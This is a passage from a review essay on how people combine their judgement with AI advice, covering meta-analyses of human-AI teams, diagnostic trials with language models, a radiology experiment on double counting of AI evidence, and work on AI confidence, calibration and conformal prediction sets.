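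Hullman and colleagues accept that a proper randomised experiment can show that access to an AI raises or lowers accuracy, whatever the participants knew, so their objection doesn't invalidate the averages. It does cast doubt on explanations that blame the shortfall on people's irrationality, and on how far the average applies to staff who know their AI's error rates and how serious each mistake would be. Hullman and colleagues counted the studies in which participants lacked information but didn't measure how much better people do when they have it, so the size of that effect is an open question.

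### The average with generative AI

Most of the AI systems in the 2024 analysis were older models that did one task. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers and extract the numbers. By October 26, 2026, the agents had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

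Teams again beat people alone, by 0.53 (interval 0.45 to 0.61), and fell short of the better member, by 0.35 (interval 0.18 to 0.52). Without the eight most unusual experiments, the shortfall was 0.20.

This is disappointing because the earlier data seemed to show progress, with the average against the better member rising from −0.56 in experiments from 2020 to 0.11 in those from 2023. The new figure doesn't continue that rise, but the two analyses cover such different systems that comparing them can't show a decline either.

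The shortfall rests on much less evidence than the gain over people alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, from 54 experiments, had a measurement of the AI working by itself. Many of the tasks involved writing or other creative work, so the averages only partly describe classification. The update covers only peer-reviewed papers, and many of the models in them were probably well behind the best available when the papers appeared.

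When each team's performance is compared with that of its better member working alone, teams in which the person and the AI handled different parts of the work did better than other teams. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test, because they compared many features without correcting for the number of comparisons, and experiments that divide the work may also differ from the others in other ways.

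Automation could have introduced errors, so an AI model from a different developer rechecked a random sample of 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions about abstracts and 83% of those about full papers, and found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. The disagreements about full papers arose where the model couldn't get the text. These samples are small, but the close match with the earlier analysis, which people did by hand, is also reassuring.

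### Doctors with a language model's help

The average benefit in medical diagnosis is smaller. Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues (2025) pooled 15 studies in which 498 doctors diagnosed cases with or without a language model, and found that the model's help improved accuracy by a g of 0.20 (interval 0.12 to 0.29). Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026) reports an update covering 42 studies up to June 2026, which gives a similar but more precise estimate of 0.22 (interval 0.18 to 0.27). This estimate averages over more than six years of research, so it may understate what the newest models can do.

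Some individual results are much larger. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopedic doctors each diagnosed 40 cases, then diagnosed them again after seeing suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among mid-level doctors and from 59% to 83% among senior ones. But the study had no comparison group, and doctors may improve on a second attempt without any AI.

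The trial of Prof. Valmed shows how misleading a before-and-after result can be without a comparison group. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that doctors who used the AI improved by 11.1 percentage points between their first and second answers, while doctors who consulted their usual sources improved by 11.7 points. The orthopedic gains were more than twice as large, so a second attempt probably doesn't explain all of them, but it is unknown how much of the improvement was due to the model.

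A randomised study, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, avoids this problem. Doctors had the right diagnosis among their top three in 105 of 140 consultations with an AI assistant (75%) and in 78 of 120 without one (65%). After statistical adjustment, the difference was 12.3 percentage points (interval 2.7 to 22.6). The AI worked during the conversation with the patient, when the doctor could still ask another question. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports that, in radiology, the benefit also depended on the format of the advice.

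Doctors advised by an AI can do better than unaided doctors and still do much worse than the AI alone, as happened in the kidney trial by Bentegeac and colleagues. A trial can add the comparison with the AI alone with little extra work, because running the model on the same cases requires no extra participants.

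## How people weigh the AI's answer against their own

On average, people advised by an AI do better than they would alone, but worse than whichever of the two is better alone. To find out why, researchers have to compare how far people move towards the AI's answer with how far they should move. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for 227 professional radiologists. The experiment measured the AI alone, the person alone and the advised person on the same chest X-rays, so it also shows which of the three suits which case.

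### The radiology experiment

The X-rays came from the records of 324 Stanford patients. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 image model trained on 224,316 X-rays. Depending on the experimental condition, radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the clinical history (doctors' notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or with both. The AI used only the image. For each possible finding, the radiologists gave a probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

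Of the radiologists, 159 read X-rays of 60 patients once each, with 15 patients in each of the four conditions. Another 33 read the same 60 patients' X-rays in all four conditions, at least two weeks apart so that they would forget their earlier readings. The other 35 read 50 patients' X-rays without the AI and then again with it. The 68 radiologists who read the same X-rays more than once are the most useful for studying how people weigh advice, because each judged the same X-ray with and without it.

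Most findings on a chest X-ray have no definitive test, and doctors order further tests mainly for patients who already look ill. Agarwal and colleagues therefore took the opinion of five chest specialists, who saw the X-ray and the patient's history, as the correct answer. They counted a finding as present if the specialists' average probability for it was above 50%. The main analysis covers two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs (airspace opacity) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

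### Better advice without better answers

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUC was 0.85, meaning there was an 85% chance that it would give a higher probability to a random X-ray with the finding than to a random one without it. Statistically combining the radiologists' probabilities with the AI's gave an AUC of 0.88, so the AI's advice could have helped the radiologists.

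The table shows how radiologists performed when they received more than the X-ray. "Error" is the gap between the reported probability and the correct answer, so a radiologist who reports a 20% probability for a finding that is absent has an error of 0.2. Standard errors are in brackets.

| | Distance from the AI's prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray only | 0.212 | 0.226 |
| Change with AI predictions | −0.040 (0.003) | +0.003 (0.004) |
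| Change with clinical history | −0.001 (0.002) | −0.009 (0.004) |

The radiologists moved their answers almost a fifth of the way towards the AI's predictions, but their error didn't fall and they took about 4% longer. Giving them the clinical history reduced their error by 4%.

The average combines two opposite effects. The AI's advice made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, but less accurate when its prediction was in the middle of the scale. Very few X-rays had a prediction above 80%, so the experiment provides little evidence about advice that a finding is almost certainly present.

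Advice also seemed to help radiologists who had been unsure without it and to harm those who had been confident that the finding was absent. This evidence is weaker because a radiologist's estimates vary by chance. Someone who puts the probability of a finding at 2% one day may put it at 10% on another, so if researchers select the most confident first readings, the second readings will tend to look worse even if the AI has no effect.

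In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) analysed the same radiologists on all 15 findings the AI made predictions for, counting each reading as right or wrong. Accuracy was 90.09% without the AI and 90.61% with it, or one more correct reading in about 190.

### The correct rule for combining evidence

The calculation is easiest in odds, where a probability of 80% is 4 to 1. By Bayes' theorem, new evidence multiplies the odds by its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more often the evidence appears when the finding is present than when it is absent.

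If two pieces of evidence are independent, their likelihood ratios both multiply the odds. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000, so the odds of having it start at 1 to 999. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of sick people and 1% of healthy ones, so a flag multiplies the odds by 70. One flag raises the odds to 70 to 999, a probability of 6.5%. Two independent flags raise them to 4,900 to 999, a probability of 83%.

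A radiologist and an AI that look at the same X-ray do not have independent evidence. Suppose a finding starts at even odds, and a certain shadow is four times as common with the finding as without it. The radiologist notices the shadow and puts the odds at 4 to 1. The AI also gives 4 to 1, based only on the same shadow. Its prediction adds no information, so the correct odds are still 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A radiologist who treats the two readings as independent gets 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or 94%.

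The correct likelihood ratio therefore has to take account of what the radiologist already knows. It is how many times more often the AI gives this prediction when the finding is present than when it is absent, among X-rays that look the same to this radiologist. In the shadow example, the AI gives the prediction equally often in both cases, so the ratio is 1.

Agarwal and colleagues describe departures from this rule with two weights:

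log(final odds) = d × log(odds from the person's own evidence) + b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction).

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The correct rule has b = d = 1 and uses the likelihood ratio that allows for overlap. People can depart from it in three ways:

- *Automation neglect* means giving the AI's evidence less weight than one's own (b < d).
- *Automation bias* means giving it more weight (b > d).
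- *Signal dependence neglect* means using the AI's likelihood ratio across all cases, as if its evidence were independent of one's own.

### Why double counting does harm and underweighting doesn't

Suppose a radiologist recommends follow-up when the odds of a finding exceed 1 to 2 (a probability of one third). This is close to the median threshold in the experiment, where radiologists treated a false alarm as about half as bad as a missed finding.

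A radiologist's own evidence gives odds of 1 to 8, so without the AI there would be no follow-up. After allowing for overlap, the AI's evidence should multiply the odds by 9, raising them to 9 to 8, so the patient should have follow-up. If the radiologist gives the AI half the proper weight (b = 0.5), its evidence multiplies the odds by only 3, to 3 to 8, and the decision is the same as it would have been without the AI.

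If the AI's evidence had been strong enough to multiply the odds by 25, giving it half weight would have multiplied them by 5, resulting in odds of 5 to 8. The radiologist would then recommend follow-up, as the full evidence supports. Underweighting makes the odds move less but in the same direction, so whenever the smaller move crosses the threshold, the full move would cross it too. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, for this reason, underweighting alone can never make advice harmful on average, as long as people give their own evidence its full weight (d = 1).

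There is no such protection against double counting. Suppose 15% of patients have a finding, and the radiologist and the AI each put its probability at 30% based on the same features of an X-ray. The correct probability is still 30%, which is below the threshold for follow-up. But a radiologist who thinks the AI's evidence is independent will treat its 30% as another reason to suspect the finding, because it is higher than the usual 15%. The radiologist will then multiply the odds by 0.43/0.18 ≈ 2.4 (the odds at 30% divided by the odds at 15%), which raises the probability from 30% to 51% and leads to an unnecessary follow-up. Even if the radiologist gives the AI only about a quarter of the weight that independent evidence would deserve, the probability rises to 35%, just enough to cross the threshold.

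Double counting can move people in the wrong direction. Suppose the radiologist's own estimate is 60% and the AI, looking at the same image, gives 30%. The disagreement is a reason to become less sure. But 30% is higher than the 15% base rate, so a radiologist who treats the AI as independent becomes more sure. Underweighting the AI's answer makes this mistake smaller but doesn't reverse it.

This would explain why the AI's uncertain predictions did harm. Both findings were uncommon, so a prediction of 30% or 50% looks like evidence for the finding even when it should lower a suspicious radiologist's estimate. A prediction close to zero lowers the probability under either way of counting.

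### What the radiologists did

To test this explanation, Agarwal and colleagues needed the correct probability for each combination of answers, so they trained a statistical model to predict the specialists' verdict from a radiologist's unaided probabilities and the AI's predictions. They then compared the model's results with the probabilities that radiologists gave after seeing the AI's predictions.

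The version with signal dependence neglect, in which radiologists ignore the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own, fitted far better than two versions that allowed for overlap. Its misfit score was 3.3, compared with 29.3 and 32.2. The radiologists also gave the AI's evidence too little weight. The estimated weights were b = 0.26 for the AI's evidence and d = 0.88 for their own, so AI evidence that should have multiplied the odds by 10 multiplied them by only about 1.8.

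Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the readings by what would happen if a radiologist treated the AI's evidence as independent. A negative number in the table means the error fell.

| Effect of treating the AI as independent | Share of readings | Observed change in error | Change with correct combining | Change in the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 | −0.018 |
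| Right direction, possibly too far | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 | +0.001 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 | +0.023 |

The fitted model predicts the correct sign in every row but greatly understates the size of the changes. Weighting the observed changes by their shares gives +0.002, which is why the average effect was almost zero. The same calculation for correct combining gives −0.077, a reduction of about a third of the radiologists' error. Some of that gain probably does not come from the AI, because the statistical model also corrects radiologists whose own probabilities are too high or too low.

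The evidence for double counting is stronger than the evidence for underweighting. When Agarwal and colleagues adjusted each radiologist's unaided probabilities to match how often the findings were present, the weights became 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist. Underweighting of the AI (automation neglect) almost disappeared, so part of the apparent distrust of the AI may just reflect how radiologists use a probability scale. The version of the model with double counting (signal dependence neglect) still fitted best.

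Other studies seem to show automation bias instead. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

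These drops are alarming, but they don't contradict the other experiment. Someone who gives a good adviser exactly the right weight will still accept some of its mistakes, so lower accuracy on those cases doesn't show that people gave the adviser too much weight. To establish automation bias in the sense used here, researchers would also have to count the correct suggestions that people rejected. The size of the drop among inexperienced radiologists does suggest that they had little confidence in their own reading.

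### Do people reason in odds?

The weights b and d summarise behaviour, but people may not think in anything like these terms. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 people to judge whether the person in a photograph was over 21, using a set of 160 photographs. Participants gave a probability, saw an AI's verdict ("More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21"), and could then revise their answer. The AI was right 76% of the time, and the participants' first answers were right 61% of the time.

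Fitting the same kind of formula again showed automation neglect, with weights of 0.51 for the AI and 0.78 for the participants' own judgement. But the formula described their behaviour poorly. When beliefs are updated in odds, someone who is almost certain should hardly change their confidence after one piece of moderate evidence. The participants changed theirs most when they were almost certain and the AI contradicted them, and hardly at all when it confirmed a confident answer.

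A simpler rule worked better. If the AI's verdict agrees with which side of 50% a person is on, they keep their probability. If it disagrees, they move part of the way towards 50%:

new probability = 0.44 × old probability + 0.56 × 0.5.

Under this rule, somebody who thinks there is a 10% chance that the person is over 21 would move to about 32% after the verdict "Over 21", and somebody at 70% would stay there. The rule captured 91% of the predictable variation in the average answers, compared with 42% for the odds formula. But when the researchers fitted each participant's answers separately and let the turning point vary, this kind of rule was better for 62% of participants and the odds formula was better for 38%.

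Under the simpler rule, agreement from the AI doesn't make people any surer, which matters for double counting. However, the photograph task gave only a verdict, while the radiologists saw a number, which makes it easier to treat 30% as new information. When Kovach and colleagues re-analysed the radiologists' answers, they found suggestive signs of the same large movements when a fairly confident AI contradicted a confident radiologist. So the radiologists fairly clearly combined the evidence badly, but it is less clear how they were reasoning.

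### Who should decide each X-ray

The best allocation of cases doesn't depend on which description is right, because Agarwal and colleagues calculated it directly from the errors of the three modes. A policy looks at the AI's prediction for an X-ray and gives the case to the AI alone, an unaided radiologist or an advised radiologist, whichever has the lowest value of

m × (expected decision loss) + (cost of the radiologist's time).

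Here m is the cost of a missed finding in dollars, and a false alarm counts as a fraction of a missed finding in the expected loss. A radiologist's reading costs $10 with or without the AI's advice, and the AI costs nothing. If a missed finding costs $1,000, using a radiologist is worthwhile only if it prevents the equivalent of at least one missed finding in every 100 cases.

The table gives the results for airspace opacity.

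| Cost of a missed finding | Radiologists as they behaved | Radiologists who combine evidence correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Below $100 | AI decides almost all cases | AI decides almost all cases |
| Very high | AI decides 49%; radiologists decide 51%, mostly unaided | AI still decides 21% at $10,000; advised radiologists decide the rest |

Since most of the 51% go to unaided radiologists, advised radiologists decide at most about a quarter of all cases. When the AI is confident that the finding is absent, its advice helps radiologists, but the AI does even better alone and takes none of their time. When the AI is uncertain, radiologists do better than the AI, but seeing its prediction makes them worse.

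If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, seeing the AI's prediction could only help them, so there would be no reason to hide it. The AI would still handle the cases where a radiologist's opinion wouldn't change the decision. A hospital might get some of this benefit without changing how its radiologists think, by using a formula to combine their independent answers with the AI's predictions. Agarwal and colleagues leave this for future work because radiologists might report different probabilities if they knew a formula would adjust them.

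Given how the radiologists actually behaved, the policy with the fewest costly errors also saves $4.90 a case compared with having a radiologist read every case. That saving is probably higher than a real hospital would see, because the calculation considers one finding at a time. If a second finding also needed a radiologist for half the patients, independently of the first, about three quarters of patients would need a radiologist for at least one finding.

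The unaided radiologists in the experiment also read a random mix of X-rays, so, as with CoDoC, their accuracy might change if they received mostly the ones on which the AI was unsure. Even so, Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-authored the experiment, has concluded that AI systems and radiologists should have clearly separate roles, a view he shares with the physician Eric Topol, according to a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, RSNA (2025).

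### Would a better algorithm rescue the advised radiologist?

CheXpert is old, and a stronger model would change the shares. It would not necessarily send more cases to advised people. In the theory of Amin and colleagues, a person and an AI estimate an unknown quantity, and the *precision* of each is 1 divided by the variance of their evidence. If the person double counts everything they share with the AI, their expected squared error with advice is

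1/T + 2λA/T²,

where A is the AI's precision, λ is the share of its information that the person already has, and T is the total of A, the person's precision and the precision of what was known at the start. The last term is the penalty for overlap.

The table uses this formula with λ = 2/3 and sets both of the other precisions to 1.

| AI's precision | Person alone | AI alone | Advised person | Best mode |
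|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.500 | 0.714 | 0.509 | Person |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.481 | Advised person |
| 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.456 | AI |

Having the AI advise a person is the best option only when the AI's precision is between about 0.67 and 1.11, a narrow range around the person's own precision. A better AI makes the people it advises more accurate, but its own accuracy improves faster than theirs. The range is wider when the AI's information overlaps less with the person's, so an AI that supplied information radiologists don't have might help them more than one that reads the same image better.

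The theory doesn't account for people giving the AI's answer too little weight, but the kidney trial also suggests that they do. GPT-5 did much better than the doctors in that trial, and they failed to use much of its advantage. We don't know whether today's models cause the same double counting on X-rays. If a system explained its reasons, radiologists might see that it was relying on the shadow they had already noticed, or they might just find it more persuasive.

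### Whose opinion counts as correct

The specialists' opinion can be wrong, and some of the results change when a different standard replaces it. The table shows how the AI ranks among the radiologists under several standards, and how its predictions change the radiologists' error when they have no clinical history.

| Standard | Share of radiologists the AI beats | Change in error with AI |
|---|---|---|
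| Five specialists, cut-off at 50% | 78% | +0.003 (0.004) |
| Five specialists, cut-off at 30% | 78% | −0.001 (0.004) |
| Only cases where the specialists were clear | 61% | +0.007 (0.004) |
| Other participants, with history | 43% | +0.008 (0.004) |
| Other participants, X-ray only | 48% | +0.019 (0.004) |

The claim that the AI beats most radiologists depends heavily on treating the specialists' judgments as correct. The AI ranks slightly below the middle when it is scored against the average opinion of the other participants instead. That standard favours the participants because it repeats any mistakes they share, but the specialists may also share mistakes. The proportion of cases that the AI should decide alone could therefore be quite different if researchers knew which patients really had the finding.

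The finding that the advice did not help is more robust. The advice did not clearly improve performance under any of these standards, and it clearly did harm under the last one. When Agarwal and colleagues compared radiologists with the specialists' average probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict, advice reduced the error by 0.006, which is barely distinguishable from zero.

The evidence that clinical history helps is weaker. The specialists had read the history, so a radiologist who also read it was more likely to agree with them, whether or not it pointed to the right answer. Measured against the participants who saw only the X-ray, history gave no benefit. Some of the 4% improvement may be real, but the experiment can't separate it from agreement between people who read the same notes.

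### Could radiologists learn to do better?

The radiologists had little opportunity to learn how to use this AI. Before starting, they read about its accuracy, saw 50 example X-rays with its predictions, and had to answer questions about it correctly. About 60% had used some AI tool for radiology before. But a radiologist who knows that an AI is accurate may still not know how much its predictions overlap with their own judgement, and they need to know this to avoid double counting.

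The photograph experiment supports this. Kovach and colleagues told about half of the participants how often the AI was right for people over and under 21, but this hardly changed how they revised their answers. Participants also didn't become noticeably more accurate over the 160 photographs. The researchers suggest that people may need to know how informative the AI is on a particular kind of case, and how its prediction depends on what they have already seen.

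A hospital could use its own records to show radiologists how many patients had the finding when they and the AI both estimated a 30% chance of it, instead of giving them the AI's overall accuracy. Radiologists might learn the same thing more slowly from feedback on correct answers, but the experiment wasn't designed to test either approach.

In the main analysis, 48% of radiologists became more accurate with the AI. Martin found that radiologists who were less accurate to begin with gained more. Martin also found that, among radiologists with similar accuracy, those whose average confidence was closer to their actual accuracy gained more. An increase of one standard deviation in that match was associated with an extra gain of about half a percentage point. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that teaching radiologists to judge their own accuracy would help them use the AI.

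## What confidence tells each side

Suppose a model sorts skin lesions into ten types, gives every answer a confidence of 80%, and is right 80% of the time. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but a dermatologist can't use it to work out which answers to doubt.

A second model is also right on 80 lesions out of 100. It gives 80 of its answers a confidence of 95%, and 76 of those are right. It gives the other 20 a confidence of 20%, and 4 of those are right. This model is calibrated too, but the dermatologist can use its confidence to tell which lesions to decide alone. If the dermatologist is right 70% of the time on any lesion, following the model on the 80 and deciding the other 20 alone gives 76 + 14 = 90 correct answers. With the first model, the best policy is to follow it every time, which gives 80.

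The second model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, so it has better metacognitive sensitivity. Researchers often measure this with an AUC, the chance that a random right answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for the first model and 0.875 for the second. (The AUC in the radiology experiment compared patients with and without a finding, which is a different question.)

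Calibration is easier to repair than sensitivity, because a hospital can rescale the AI's confidence scores using past cases. Rescaling doesn't change the order of the scores, so improving sensitivity usually takes a different model or different training.

### A less accurate AI can be the better adviser

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, worked out how much sensitivity is worth to an advised person. In their model, the AI is right with probability θ. Its confidence, measured in log-odds, follows one bell curve when it is right and another when it is wrong. The two curves are equally wide, and d is the distance between their centres divided by their standard deviation. The person is right with probability c on every case, and follows the AI only when its confidence implies a better chance than c. The person's accuracy with advice is then

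c × [θ × Φ(r) + (1 − θ) × Φ(r + d)] + θ × [1 − Φ(r)],

where r = (logit c − logit θ) / d − d/2, logit means log-odds, and Φ is again the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The first bracket is the share of cases in which the person keeps their own answer. The last term is the share in which the person follows the AI and the AI is right.

They then tested the idea on 110 people, who watched three-second animations of coloured dots and said which of four colours was the most common. After answering, participants saw an AI's answer and confidence and could change their minds. They learned the correct answer after each of the 100 trials. Each participant worked with one of five AIs. The predictions in the table come from putting c = 0.55, the participants' average accuracy without advice, into the formula.

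| AI's accuracy | AI's AUC | Person before advice | Person after advice | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 77% |

The last AI was 11 percentage points less accurate than the others, but people who worked with it did significantly better than people who worked with any of the first three. They also beat the better member of the team by 21 points, compared with only 1 point for people advised by the first AI.

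A deferral system could apply the confidence threshold that an ideal person would use, without showing anyone a score. By the formula, such a system would be 82% accurate with the fourth AI, about 4 points higher than the people who received advice. Good metacognitive sensitivity is therefore at least as strong an argument for deferral as for giving people advice.

The formula assumes that the person is equally accurate whether the AI's confidence is high or low. That may be nearly true of the animations, which all contained the same numbers of dots. But X-rays that a model classifies with low confidence are often hard for radiologists too, so having a radiologist step in would help less.

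Buyers may not often have to choose between accuracy and sensitivity, which is how well an AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Li and Steyvers compared 102 variants of open language models on a reading test and found a correlation of 0.84 between accuracy and sensitivity, though a few Llama models combined low accuracy with informative confidence. If the person is only guessing, sensitivity makes no difference, because the person should always follow the more accurate AI.

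### Why a calibrated score can still mislead

A person advised by an AI has an opinion before seeing its score, which creates a problem that ordinary calibration doesn't solve. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) analyses this problem for yes-or-no decisions. It assumes that a rational doctor becomes more willing to treat a patient, or at least no less willing, as the AI's score or the doctor's own suspicion rises.

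Here is an invented example with 200 patients, of whom 100 are ill.

| | AI's score is 0.4 | AI's score is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor suspects the disease | 35 of 50 ill | 20 of 50 ill |
| Doctor doesn't suspect it | 5 of 50 ill | 40 of 50 ill |

The score is calibrated, since 40 of the 100 patients with a score of 0.4 are ill, as are 60 of the 100 with a score of 0.6. The doctor's suspicion is also informative, because 55% of the patients the doctor suspects are ill, compared with 45% of the others. But among the patients the doctor suspects, those with the higher score are less likely to be ill. This could happen if old scars look like the disease to both the doctor and the AI, which would put many healthy patients with scars in the top right cell.

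The best policy is to treat suspected patients who score 0.4 and unsuspected patients who score 0.6, which gives 150 correct decisions. But a doctor is unlikely to treat a suspected patient who scores 0.4 and send home another suspected patient who scores 0.6. If the doctor's willingness to treat never falls as the score or the suspicion rises, they can make at most 140 correct decisions.

To rule this out, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose a condition called *human alignment*. If h is the person's confidence that the answer is yes and b is the AI's, then

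P(yes | h, b) ≤ P(yes | h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′.

Suppose that whenever the doctor and the AI are both at least as confident of illness in one group of patients as in another, the first group contains at least as large a share of ill patients. If this condition holds, some policy that a rational doctor might adopt is provably the best possible one. If it holds only approximately, the loss is at most proportional to the size of the violations. Calibration alone does not guarantee this, even when the AI's score is the exact probability of disease given everything the AI can see, because the doctor may have seen something else.

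Their remedy is to calibrate the score separately for each level of the person's confidence, a form of *multicalibration*. In the example, a score of 0.4 would become 0.7 for suspected patients and 0.1 for the others, while a score of 0.6 would become 0.4 for suspected patients and 0.8 for the others. The system would need the doctor's opinion before calculating the score.

Once it has done that, however, the new score already combines both judgements. A combining rule could treat every patient who scores above 0.5 and get the same 150 patients right. Giving the doctor the final say improves accuracy only if the doctor knows something that their stated level of suspicion didn't convey.

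### Does alignment help real people?

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez first looked for evidence in an existing dataset of 15,063 answers from 471 Americans on four tasks. Participants judged the period of a painting, whether a comment was sarcastic, which city a photograph showed, and whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year. The AI's scores were closest to alignment on the cities and furthest from it on the incomes. People with advice did better than people without it on all four tasks, but the cities were the only task on which they beat the AI working alone.

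The four tasks differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence. Advised people nearly matched the AI on the income task, which was the least aligned (an AUC of 79.9% against 80.0%). They fell well short of it on the paintings task, which was better aligned (82.0% against 86.7%).

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) later ran an experiment, reported in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, in which people guessed the colour of a card drawn from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Participants saw 21 of the cards, gave their confidence that the drawn card was red, saw the AI's probability and guessed again. Three groups of about 100 people used the same AI, which was calibrated by design.

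The researchers varied alignment by choosing which cards people saw. In the worst-aligned group, participants tended to see too many red cards when the pile had fewer reds than the AI's probability implied, and too few when it had more. When people first guessed the less common colour, those in the two well-aligned groups switched to the more common one more often, by at least 15 percentage points.

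That comparison overstates the benefit of alignment, because the groups also saw different cards. A fairer test comes from a fourth group, which saw the same kind of misleading cards as the worst-aligned group, but with AI probabilities that the researchers had recalibrated using data from another 302 people. The largest violation of alignment fell from 0.20 to 0.12, and people's final guesses improved by about 2 points. The evidence for this improvement was strong when the first guess had been right and weak when it had been wrong. The researchers expect a more thorough realignment to have a larger effect, and it might, but so far the benefit of adjusting the scores looks small.

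The theory doesn't fully explain the 15-point gap either. In theory, misalignment lowers the best result a rational person can achieve, but in the card game that limit was almost the same in every group. Alignment may help more by making a good policy easier to find than by raising that limit. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies this possibility mathematically.

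Suppose a person has 4 levels of confidence and the AI has 10. Without alignment, the person has to learn the best decision for each of the 40 combinations. With alignment, they need only 4 cut-offs, one for each level of their own confidence, because once the AI's score is high enough to justify a yes, any higher score justifies it too. Over T cases, the total loss while learning can be as bad as a multiple of

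√(|H| × |B| × T)

without alignment, where |H| and |B| are the numbers of human and AI confidence levels. With perfect alignment, a good learner's loss grows no faster than √(|H| × T × log T), so the number of AI levels drops out.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues ran learning algorithms on the data from both earlier studies. Algorithms that looked for cut-offs lost less than one that learned every combination separately, in all four card groups and in every task except the one on incomes. People may not learn the way these algorithms do. Both the theory and the test also assume that the learner finds out the correct answer after every decision, but radiologists often don't.

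### Confidence shown in colour and in words

People can use an AI's confidence very well under good conditions. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022) asked 132 people to sort 256 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For three quarters of the photographs, participants also saw a grid of the categories, with darker green for those the AI rated more probable. High confidence appeared as one dark square and low confidence as several pale ones. Each participant worked with one of three AIs, of which one was worse than people at the task, one was about as good, and one was better.

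Advice from each of the three AIs made people more accurate. People advised by the weakest AI were also more accurate than it was, so they weren't simply copying its answers. The teams were almost as accurate as they would have been with a perfect choice between the person's answer and the AI's. They could in principle do better than that, because the grid also showed the AI's second and third choices, and a participant could recognise the right answer among those even if the participant and the AI would both have been wrong alone.

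The radiologists in the previous section did much worse with their AI, and were less accurate when it was unsure. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest some reasons why their own participants succeeded: everybody is an expert on cats and chairs, participants had to rate their own confidence, and they saw the correct answer after every photograph. We can't tell from the experiment how much the green squares helped, because no group saw the AI's answer without its confidence. The experiment also used an image network that predates the current generation of models, so the participants' success is better evidence about people than about today's AI.

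Seeing the AI's confidence can also change a person's own. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) studies whether people's confidence in themselves moves towards the AI's when the AI acts as an adviser, a peer, or a decision-maker under human supervision. Such a shift would matter for combining rules and multicalibration, because both treat the person's confidence as separate evidence. A system that uses the person's confidence should therefore ask for it before showing its own.

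Language models add another difficulty, because users usually read an explanation instead of a confidence score. A score can be calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, as Li and Steyvers did for multiple-choice tests. But the text of the answer may give no hint of that score, and an answer with a low score can read as smoothly as one with a high score.

Steyvers and colleagues studied this gap in *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025). According to Li and Steyvers's summary, people were better at telling which answers were likely to be right when the model's explanations conveyed its confidence effectively. A person taking the model's advice therefore needs wording that reflects its confidence, while a deferral system can use the hidden confidence score directly.

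### Choosing from a short list

With all these displays, the person must decide how far to trust the AI. The system in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) removes that decision by showing a *prediction set*, a short list of labels from which the person has to choose one.

The list comes from a method called conformal prediction. Suppose a clinic wants the right type of skin lesion to be on the list 90% of the time, and has 99 past cases with known answers. For each case, it looks up the probability the model gave the correct type. It sorts these probabilities from highest to lowest and takes the 90th, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that value is 0.15, the list for each new lesion includes every type with a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives a lesion a probability of 0.55 for a mole, 0.30 for melanoma and less than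 0.15 for every other type, the dermatologist chooses between a mole and melanoma.

With m past cases and a permitted miss rate of α, the chance that the right label is on the list is, on average,

at least 1 − α and at most 1 − α + 1/(m + 1),

which is between 90% and 91% here. The guarantee doesn't require the model to be accurate or calibrated, although a bad model will produce long lists. It does require new cases to resemble the past ones, and it applies to all cases together. The list could miss the right answer much more often for a rare disease.

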